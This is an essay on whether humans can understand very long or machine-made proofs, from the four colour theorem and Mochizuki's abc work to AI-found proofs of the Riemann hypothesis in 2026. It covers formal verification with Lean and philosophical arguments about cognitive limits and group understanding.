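In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any smallest map that needs five colours. A computer then helped to show that none of them can appear in one, so no such map exists. The plan can be explained in a few sentences, but nobody could check all the cases by hand.

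The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over and check it. He thought that mathematicians who accepted the four-color theorem, whose proof relied on a computer, were letting something like experimental evidence into mathematics. Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to be sure of it, but that surveyability is not part of what makes it a proof. Teller seems right about what a proof is, but mathematicians must still decide whom or what to trust when they can't survey one.

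The word "survey" also has two senses. The logician John Alan Robinson, quoted in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (Hamami and Morris, 2019), wrote of surveying a proof in outline to grasp its overall plan. People can survey the computer-assisted four colour proof in Robinson's sense but not in Tymoczko's. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians split over whether a computer-assisted argument was a proof, although they largely agreed about conventional ones.

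The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for one person to check easily, even though people wrote it. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. About a hundred authors published the proof in several hundred papers, totaling more than 10,000 pages. At an hour a page, one person would need about five years of full-time work to read it. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the treatment of one family, the quasithin groups, was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than a thousand further pages.

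For those twenty years, other mathematicians used the classification as if it were finished, and the theorem held up, as we would expect from the argument about repairable steps. But the theorem is a chunk that very few people can unpack into its proof. Specialists have been writing a shorter proof since the 1990s, partly because those who understand the original are growing old.

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. After about four years, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. Hales then led a project that checked the whole proof with proof assistants, finishing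 in 2014. The referees had grasped the main ideas, but only the machine check covered every step.

Other mathematicians could neither check the steps of Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture nor grasp it as a whole. The conjecture is, roughly, that when two whole numbers a and b with no common factor add up to c, c is seldom much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. In 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is slightly smaller than 32. In 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, that claimed a proof using a theory and vocabulary of his own.

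Most number theorists could not follow Mochizuki's papers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing them with him in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that one crucial step had no valid justification. Mochizuki answered that they had broken the argument by treating as identical some objects that the theory must keep separate, a simplification they considered harmless. A journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists were not persuaded. Readers who don't share the author's concepts may be unable to agree on whether even a single step follows.

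### Thurston on what proofs are for

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, not just how they prove theorems. He thought people were uneasy about the proof of the four colour theorem mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted it.

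When Thurston read proofs in his own field, he also looked for the idea behind several paragraphs at once, and he often found it easier to write out the details himself than to decipher the author's. He could do this because he already had the concepts, and he knew that readers from other fields could not. Experts can explain a result to each other in minutes, but he observed that outsiders may need hours or much longer, because much of the knowledge experts share is not in their papers.

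Thurston's evidence came partly from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a long series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, and some advised students not to enter it because Thurston was finishing it off. He thought his papers had given people theorems without the ways of thinking behind them.

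When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time on lectures, notes and basic concepts, even though this left some of the theorems for others to prove. That field flourished. This is one person's account of two subjects, and foliations may have declined for other reasons, such as a shortage of good open problems. But his account fits the evidence from teaching experiments, in which students who lacked the component ideas got little from seeing a correct solution. It also suggests that what Tao calls explaining and digesting a proof is a large part of a mathematician's work and takes years.

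## Proofs made by AI in 2026: verified before they were understood

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that a computer had verified but no one could explain. Tao had warned of this kind of result in August.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood family. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread.

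On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI system. He published it as 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, records that two independent checking programs had accepted the whole proof by 23:51 UTC that day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November.

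Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also finished on 21 November. By then Rubinstein had started a guide for human readers, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, which grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Readers can therefore follow the end of the argument but have to trust the Lean code for its hardest part.

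On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the same proof in about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. The next day six checking programs accepted the shorter edition on Rubinstein's cluster. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (4 December).

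People grasped the plan of the proof much sooner than its details. *The architecture of the announced proof* divides the argument into fourteen components and describes three main steps. The first uses arithmetic to bound sums over primes, the second uses analysis to turn that bound into a region without zeros, and the third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to show that the remaining zeros lie on the line. The second and third steps use well-understood methods. The first uses several specialised theories, including long chains of theta lifts, a technique for carrying functions from one symmetric setting to another. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

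### How long the proof would take to read

Suppose a person reads Lean code at ten seconds a line for 20 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, as in the lifetime study budget.

| Version | Lines | Hours | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,000,000 | 47,222 | 49 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 833 | 42 weeks |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 211 | 11 weeks |

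Reading the original would take more than a career of 43,200 hours. Reading the compact edition would take less than one winter, but this estimate leaves out most of the work. The reader must first learn Lean and the theories behind the proof, which alone could take years. Ten seconds may also be far too short for a dense line, and the readable edition is probably four times as long as the compact one because it spells out more. Even someone who read every line at this speed would only have checked the proof locally, which the computer had already done.

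Alpöge also mentioned a version in ordinary prose, more than 250,000 pages long, which he considered unreadable and did not release. At an hour a page, reading it would take nearly six such careers.

### What a machine check establishes

Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal check goes down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this checking. Buzzard lists four questions to ask before trusting the result in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

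| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis | How a proof could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem? | Yes. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it. | The code states something weaker or different. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it. | Some files contain errors. |
| Does the code prove that statement from the standard axioms alone? | Yes. Two programs matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's, and Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms. | The code relies on an unproved assumption. |
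| Do independent checkers accept the proof? | Yes. Lean's own kernel and several others did. | A bug in a checker lets a false proof through. |

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and small slips matter. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert spots this easily. But the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made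 the theorem false.

Errors of this kind may be common. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's check of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

A kernel can also be wrong. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes how Ramana Kumar used a bug in Lean's kernel in July to "prove" that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false. A second checker, nanoda, accepted the proof too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced new checkers in October, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, so a sceptic might not want to rely on it alone to check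 another of Claude's proofs. But Lean's own kernel and two older checkers also accepted the compact edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof. If that proof were false, each of them would need an undetected bug that let it through. The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, and arguably more reliable than most proofs that only human referees have checked.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the claimed results include a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. Xena adds that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity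 conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

Other people began to build on the release within weeks. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists some of this work. For example, Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of one of the results on the zeta function, and Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication to other number systems. Extending a result usually requires some understanding of its proof, but using it may require only the statement. In either case, an AI system may have done part of the work.

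In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) respond to calls to formalise the whole subject quickly. They welcome the goal but warn that a careless effort would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Their concern seems reasonable, because if a library contains a wrong definition, every theorem that uses it may be about the wrong thing, and the kernel, which only checks proofs, will not detect the error.

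### When simpler proofs followed within days

Some AI proofs quickly became easier to follow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

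In the last week of October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that this is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's method as roughly n × log log n / √(log n). With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring a constant, this is n/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and n/16 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0, which refutes the hypothesis, but this happens too slowly for the method to have much practical use.

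By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds, and Computational Complexity recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month after the original announcements.

Researchers had also used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard, and those results lost their support. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing the hypothesis with an older one from 1990, which rules out only much faster methods, such as one taking 2^(n^0.99) steps. They showed that the usual way of deriving hardness results still works with the older hypothesis but gives weaker results.

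In August Alpöge and a colleague announced a proof, produced by an internal version of Claude, that more than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line (the line in the Riemann hypothesis). Three weeks later Lamzouri presented the result to a general mathematical audience in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof that Lamzouri posted in September and a slight improvement by Knausgård from October.

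These cases probably went quickly because many specialists already had most of the chunks and schemas they needed. But few people know well all the theories used in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as the burden of knowledge would lead us to expect. There is also a selection effect, because proofs that nobody manages to simplify attract less attention.

### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from human ones

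Long proofs may also be hard to follow because of how AI systems build them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook that starts from a few basic assumptions and builds each result on earlier ones. The models could cite any definition, basic assumption or earlier proposition, but they could not see a human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 did the task three times, and two newer models did it once each. Li and colleagues compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

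In Heath's version, 13% of citations went to definitions and basic assumptions and the rest to earlier propositions. For Opus, the figure was about 40%, and the earlier propositions it cited tended to be from further back. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer propositions it had already proved made almost no difference.

One of Euclid's propositions is that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. For example, 6 is to 2 as 9 is to 3, and 8 is to 2 as 12 is to 3. The human proof cites three earlier theorems about proportions. The AI proof checks the claim directly from the definition of proportion.

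Li and colleagues suggest that people establish general results partly to save mental effort, while a model treats everything on its list alike. A proof from the definitions unpacks a theorem that an experienced mathematician would use as one chunk. But the longer proof may be easier for a reader who doesn't know the theorem, since it requires less prior knowledge. The expertise reversal effect describes much the same difference between beginners and experts. Li and colleagues did not test readers, so the effect on understanding is a guess.

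The figure of 40% also exaggerates how much the models neglected established results. Heath's version has 1,889 citations, against an average of about 3,575 for Opus. About 1,640 of Heath's citations and 2,150 of Opus's are to earlier propositions, so Opus cited more propositions than Heath did, but it added far more definitions and basic assumptions. Some of that difference arises because Heath often left basic assumptions unstated, while the researchers told the models to list everything they used. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same logical path as the human proof and differed only in the level of detail. This objection applies less to the finding that Opus cited propositions from further back than the human proofs did, which fits the complaint that AI proofs re-derive results a mathematician would simply quote.

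Nobody has run the same comparison on the Riemann proof. A rewrite shortened it from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, so much of the original was presumably repetition or detail that general lemmas could replace.

### From a first proof to standard theory

Tao starts with a simple goal, to solve as many problems as possible, and repeatedly corrects it to arrive at his five stages. That goal alone would produce many wrong solutions, and even a verified solution may be one that nobody can understand or use. He considers the last stage, canonicalization, the slowest and most valuable. In this stage, a result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

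| Stage | Riemann hypothesis | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | 20 November, Alpöge with Claude | Last week of October, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Verification | Complete within a day | OpenAI released a Lean proof with its paper |
| Explanation | Partial, with thirteen hypotheses unproved in Rubinstein's guide | O'Donnell's and Kintali's simpler proofs within days |
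| Digestion and acceptance | Accepted as correct, with digestion just beginning | Brunner and colleagues were revising its consequences within weeks |
| Canonicalization | Not yet | Not yet |

Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which results pile up at each stage faster than people can move them to the next. For the Riemann hypothesis, the delay is in explanation, while many papers in the October release were still waiting to be verified.

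Clear writing alone may not solve the problem. Tao says AI-written proofs often explain trivial points at length and new ideas too briefly. He also warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao came to understand Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling angrily through his papers. Teaching experiments give some support to the idea that struggle can help, but only for readers who later get a clear explanation.

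Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, Alpöge published too soon. He said that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof, and McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's shorter version both started from the published code. If Alpöge had kept the proof private until he could explain it, he and a few colleagues would have had to do this work themselves.

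### Whether an unread proof is enough

Some critics go further than Tao. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, generalise it and use it. They thought nobody would do this for the long, dull verifications that computers produce. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) cites their paper and, in its subtitle, calls automated proof-solving "the Same Old Dead End".

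The criticism fits the Riemann proof in one respect, since nobody has read all 17 million lines. But there was a social process around it. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people ran the code, and programmers in several groups had written separate checkers. Kumar's attack on Lean's kernel in July was part of this process, because it exposed a weakness that the developers then worked to remove. People can apparently come to trust a proof by examining the statement and the checkers instead of the argument, but this gives them very little of the insight they would get from reading and discussing the proof.

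De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make that loss their main objection. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. Traditionally, anyone with enough training could check a proof without relying on another person's word. A reader of the Riemann proof can rerun the checkers, which is better than taking Alpöge's word for it, but must still trust software that few people could verify themselves. Mathematicians had already accepted proofs too long for one person to survey, but in those cases someone understood the main ideas. Whether the Lean code counts as a proof is partly a matter of definition, and the theorem is equally certain either way. The stronger part of the criticism is that the proof has so far given number theorists few ideas they can use elsewhere.

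When Alpöge announced the proof, he predicted that others would soon simplify it massively. The compact version appeared five days later, but Claude helped write that one too, and a shorter program is only a start on an explanation. Rubinstein's guide contains thirteen hypotheses, and a better measure of progress would be how many of them number theorists can prove in terms they understand, and whether they can then use the same ideas on a different problem.

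## Arguments over whether human understanding has a ceiling

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether people could eventually understand every argument, partly because they mean different things by "understand". Even if nobody can explain a proof when it first appears, someone may explain it later.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum thread, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch answers that if our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If they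 lack something no machine could add, part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in Greek gods.

In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Patel asked Deutsch why AI systems would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch said that the brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. He argued that even if certain ideas needed a special part of the brain that humans don't have, that part would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

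But a person can run a program without understanding it. One reader in the thread pointed out that someone with endless time and an endless notebook could calculate a gigantic number by hand and still be unable to explain anything about it. Another replied that Deutsch never equates computing with explaining. That is fair, but then the brain's power as a computer doesn't show that people can explain everything. The comparison with Greek gods doesn't show it either, because electrons are natural and monkeys can't understand them, so there may also be natural things that we can't understand. Deutsch tentatively suggests that humans gained the ability to explain things in a single jump, which would set us apart from monkeys.

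Extra hardware, such as a brain implant, also changes who is doing the understanding. Another reader thought that an adult could not meaningfully explain to their kindergarten self what group theory implies for semiconductors, even though the child could have learned to manipulate the symbols. People with implants might be able to follow any argument, but that is little evidence about what people with today's working memory can understand.

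Patel also asked about Americans who can't total a bank deposit slip, more than a fifth of the population in one survey. Deutsch attributed their difficulty to "software", meaning knowledge, culture and what people want to learn. The research on chess players and baseball fans supports him in part, because knowledge explains much of what they can do. However, weeks of training barely change working memory capacity, and among pianists capacity still mattered after years of practice. Deutsch can accept these findings because he allows for limits of memory, but we then learn little from his claim about what people can understand while those limits remain.

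### Minds with blind spots

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn starts from the differences between species. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. He asks readers to imagine a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the idea of atoms, so it would never learn the reason.

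McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but looking inward shows us only the experience, and he doesn't expect studying the brain to reveal the link either. He accepts that centuries of failure to find the link suggest it is beyond us but don't prove it.

Jerry Fodor made a more general argument, summarised in *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020). Any finite mind has a structure that constrains what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds that such limits come from how a mind is physically built as well as from missing concepts. Working memory would be a limit of the physical kind.

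Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to grasp one. His evidence is that people are bewildered by consciousness, which bears only on grasping. Physicists have a theory of the quantum world that makes extremely accurate predictions, yet they find that world notoriously hard to make sense of. If this objection is right, science can keep producing true theories after people stop understanding them, but human understanding may still have a ceiling. A proof made and checked by computer that nobody can follow is a similar case.

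How worrying this is depends on what counts as grasping an idea. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out and explain its properties, but probably can't picture it. A line has 2 corners, a square 4 and a cube 8, because each new dimension doubles the number, so a tesseract must have 16. Anyone who follows this reasoning has some overall understanding of the tesseract without picturing it, so even a permanent failure of imagination need not prevent the kind of understanding mathematicians want.

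McGinn and others argue that some problems are permanently beyond human understanding. Boudry and colleagues challenge them to show that no combination of instruments, computers, notations and colleagues could bring people closer to an answer. Nobody could show that, and nobody could show that people can grasp every truth either. An imagined mind that can't conceive of atoms suggests why the dispute is so hard to settle, since being puzzled by a problem it could never understand would feel much like being puzzled by a hard one.

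Researchers can test the narrower claim that particular machines use ideas people can't understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines alien concepts as ideas that affect what an AI system computes but that people fundamentally can't comprehend. It contrasts this possibility with "explanatory optimism", the conjecture that people could understand such systems if they had enough time, good explanations and memory aids. The four grandmasters who learned chess concepts from AlphaZero are weak evidence for optimism, although the researchers had chosen concepts that looked teachable.

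### A short life

Many people who reject closure accept that time sets a practical limit. In the forum discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid?*, DragonGod argues that the only concepts nobody can fully grasp are those too large for working memory, and that pen, paper and enough time can overcome this. A commenter asked whether that was true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at what point it became true. If there is no sharp threshold, the cleverest people have no special reason to think they are at the top of the scale.

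Another commenter suggested that chimpanzees may fail at mathematics only because their lives are too short, their working memories are too small, and nobody will spend enough on teaching them. DragonGod strongly disagreed. Even if the suggestion is right, a lack of time would limit chimpanzees as much as cognitive closure would, because a chimpanzee that needed ten thousand years to learn arithmetic would never learn it.

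Boudry and colleagues also think science is unlikely to come to a sudden stop. They find it more plausible that progress will slow as researchers spend more and more on smaller gains, a prospect Max Planck had already described. The career records fit this view, and a lifetime has time for only about four fields at 10,000 hours each. Limited time is probably the best supported of the individual limits, because it needs no assumption about what people could do with unlimited time.

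### What a group can understand

A group can spend far more time on a problem than any of its members could alone. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics experiment on short-lived particles whose report listed 99 authors. The physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years making equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data. One of five groups then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number, and as experimentalists none of them could have revised the theory if the results required it.

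Suppose one person has evidence for a claim, another has evidence for a second claim, and a third knows only that the two claims together imply a conclusion. Nobody has all the evidence for the conclusion. Hardwig thinks we must say either that the third person knows the conclusion without having the evidence for it, or that the group knows it but no member does.

Hardwig writes about knowledge, but it is harder to say what it would mean for a group to understand something. *Group Understanding* considers two accounts and finds problems with both. On the first, a group understands something when most or all of its members do, which would rule out the 99 physicists. On the second, the group's understanding does not depend solely on its members' understanding. It would help to ask what the group can do, because if it can summarise, explain and extend the argument, denying that it understands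 seems pedantic.

A group probably needs at least one member who can relate the parts of an argument to each other. On one physics team, the members who knew most about the data drafted the paper, and the whole team then met to argue over it. Similarly, four specialists can each master one part of an argument while a fifth person, who trusts their results, works out how they fit together. This saves everyone a great deal of time. But if seven results made sense only when considered together, adding more specialists would not help, because someone would still have to relate all seven.

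Trust is also harder to establish when a group's strongest member is a machine. Hardwig points out that a layperson can judge an expert by asking other experts. If a system outperforms every expert, people can judge it only by relying on other systems or on formal proof checkers.

### An idealised calculation

A simple calculation can show how much time, capacity and knowledge each matter. Suppose, unrealistically, that an argument has a million steps and splits neatly into parts of at most four, and that the reader can turn any four parts into a chunk in ten seconds and never forgets it.

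The reader first groups the million steps into 250,000 chunks of four, then groups those into 62,500 larger chunks, and so on. For N steps, the total is N/4 + N/16 + N/64 + …, or about N ÷ 3 chunks, in about log₄ N layers. A million steps need about 333,000 chunks in ten layers. At ten seconds per chunk, that takes about 930 hours, or roughly a working year at four hours a day.

In this calculation, doubling the reader's capacity from four to eight only cuts the time to about 400 hours. Knowledge matters much more, because each layer the reader already knows divides the remaining work by four. The time per chunk matters too. A chess master who acquired 300,000 chunks in 10,000 hours would have averaged two minutes on each.

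| Layers the reader already knows | New chunks | Time at ten seconds each | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333,000 | 930 hours | 11,100 hours |
| The lowest two | 21,000 | 58 hours | 690 hours |
| The lowest five | 330 | 55 minutes | 11 hours |

The parts of real arguments are less neatly separated. A million steps form about 500 billion pairs, and this reader directly compares only about two million of them. That is enough only if each part's summary includes everything about it that affects the rest. If a detail in one branch affects a detail in a distant one, the reader has to unpack both. More than four parts may also interact at once, and even people with long practice did no better than chance on graphs with five interacting variables.

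Forgetting can stop the reader from ever finishing. Someone who studies for 20 hours a week, at ten seconds per chunk, learns 7,200 chunks a week. If they also forget 2% of their chunks every week, they need about two and a half years instead of one. At 3%, they forget chunks as fast as they learn them once they have 240,000, so they never reach 333,000. These rates are invented, and a real reader could tolerate some losses, because three quarters of the chunks are in the lowest layer and someone who remembers the layer above can look up the details.

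Other arguments may not divide into smaller steps. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that if a machine's strategy cannot be broken into steps small enough for a person to follow, people can check that it works but cannot understand why. Its example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. But professionals later learned a great deal from such programs, so experts may eventually understand a move that baffles them at first.

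A long argument may also be longer than necessary. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), the computer scientist Stan Letovsky suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. An AI system can make a proof longer by repeating a pattern without defining it. Adding the right definitions might shrink a million steps to a few thousand, but the reader would still have to learn those definitions.

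### Predictions about superhuman reasoning

If working memory stays small and people go on building chunks slowly, four things should happen as machines produce longer and less familiar arguments.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People will still be able to check the steps of very long arguments, by using computers. | Formal checkers repeatedly accept false results, or important arguments resist translation into a formal language. |
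| How well someone grasps an argument as a whole will depend mainly on the chunks they already have. | After equal study, outsiders explain and extend new arguments as well as specialists do. |
| Expertise will help mainly in its own field and neighbouring ones. | Experts master distant subjects much faster than equally able people who lack their training. |
| A machine that produces new ideas faster than people can learn them will leave a growing backlog. | The number of checked but unexplained results falls while output rises. |

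The first prediction holds much better for formal proofs than for ordinary prose. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes First Proof, a 2026 test in which AI companies and others had a week to prove ten small unpublished results. Models from OpenAI and Google together solved perhaps eight of them, at least partly. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The proofs were very hard to judge because they contained mistakes deep in tedious calculations and overstated the published results they cited.

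A formal proof avoids most of this, but people still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a society with fewer mathematicians will have fewer people who notice when a formalisation has "smuggled in the wrong question". So even checking a proof step by step depends on someone keeping a little understanding of the whole.

In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes an experience that fits the second prediction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved a problem the researcher had posed publicly in 2015. The proof ran to more than seven pages, and although it was in the researcher's own area, they struggled to see the intuition behind it or keep all its new notation in mind. They later found their own two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. It resembled proofs they had written before, and they could hold it in their head.

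This is one person's account, and people usually find their own proofs easier to remember than other people's. Still, the account suggests that specialists have an advantage only when an argument uses chunks they already know. The third prediction follows for the same reason.

The fourth prediction depends heavily on how much new arguments have in common. Suppose a reader needs a year to understand each argument and a machine produces one a day. If every argument needs entirely new ideas, the reader falls 364 arguments behind in the first year. But if a hundred of them share most of their underlying ideas, learning the first makes the other ninety-nine much easier. Mathematicians could then follow much of the machine's large output after learning a few new theories.

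Reading would still have a point even if the backlog kept growing. Litt imagines a library, written by superintelligent AI, that contains every possible proof. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and start reading it right away, because their job is already to understand things. They would have to choose which parts to read.

### Whether AI tutors could cut the time

An optimist can reply that the times above come from people who learned with books and human teachers, and that better explanations could shorten them. An author can also shorten the argument, as the researcher with the two-page proof did, and simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared within days of the first. So there is good evidence from 2026 that arguments can become much shorter, though specialists did much of the shortening.

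A tutor could also reduce the time a person spends on each chunk, but the evidence for this is weaker. The language models in the 2025 experiment on active learning did not explain the strategy well enough to teach it. The researcher with the two-page proof found the AI useful for showing which answer to aim for and for criticizing the draft, but the work still took so long that they fell behind on other things.

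At two minutes per chunk, a newcomer would need 11,100 hours to learn a million-step argument. If tutors cut learning time to a tenth, a far larger reduction than any teaching method in the experiments achieved, the argument would take 1,110 hours, and a career of study would have room for about 39 such arguments instead of 4. Even then, nobody could keep up with a company that can release 722 papers in a day, unless the papers shared most of their ideas.

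The same tools may also reduce people's reasons to learn. The researcher doubted they could have found the shorter proof without years of proving related results, and wondered whether they would have spent those years if they could have pressed a button and had the answer in an hour. A fair test of AI tutors would therefore have to run for years. It could teach two groups of beginners the same course, one with an AI tutor and one without, then ask both to explain and extend an unfamiliar machine proof without help.
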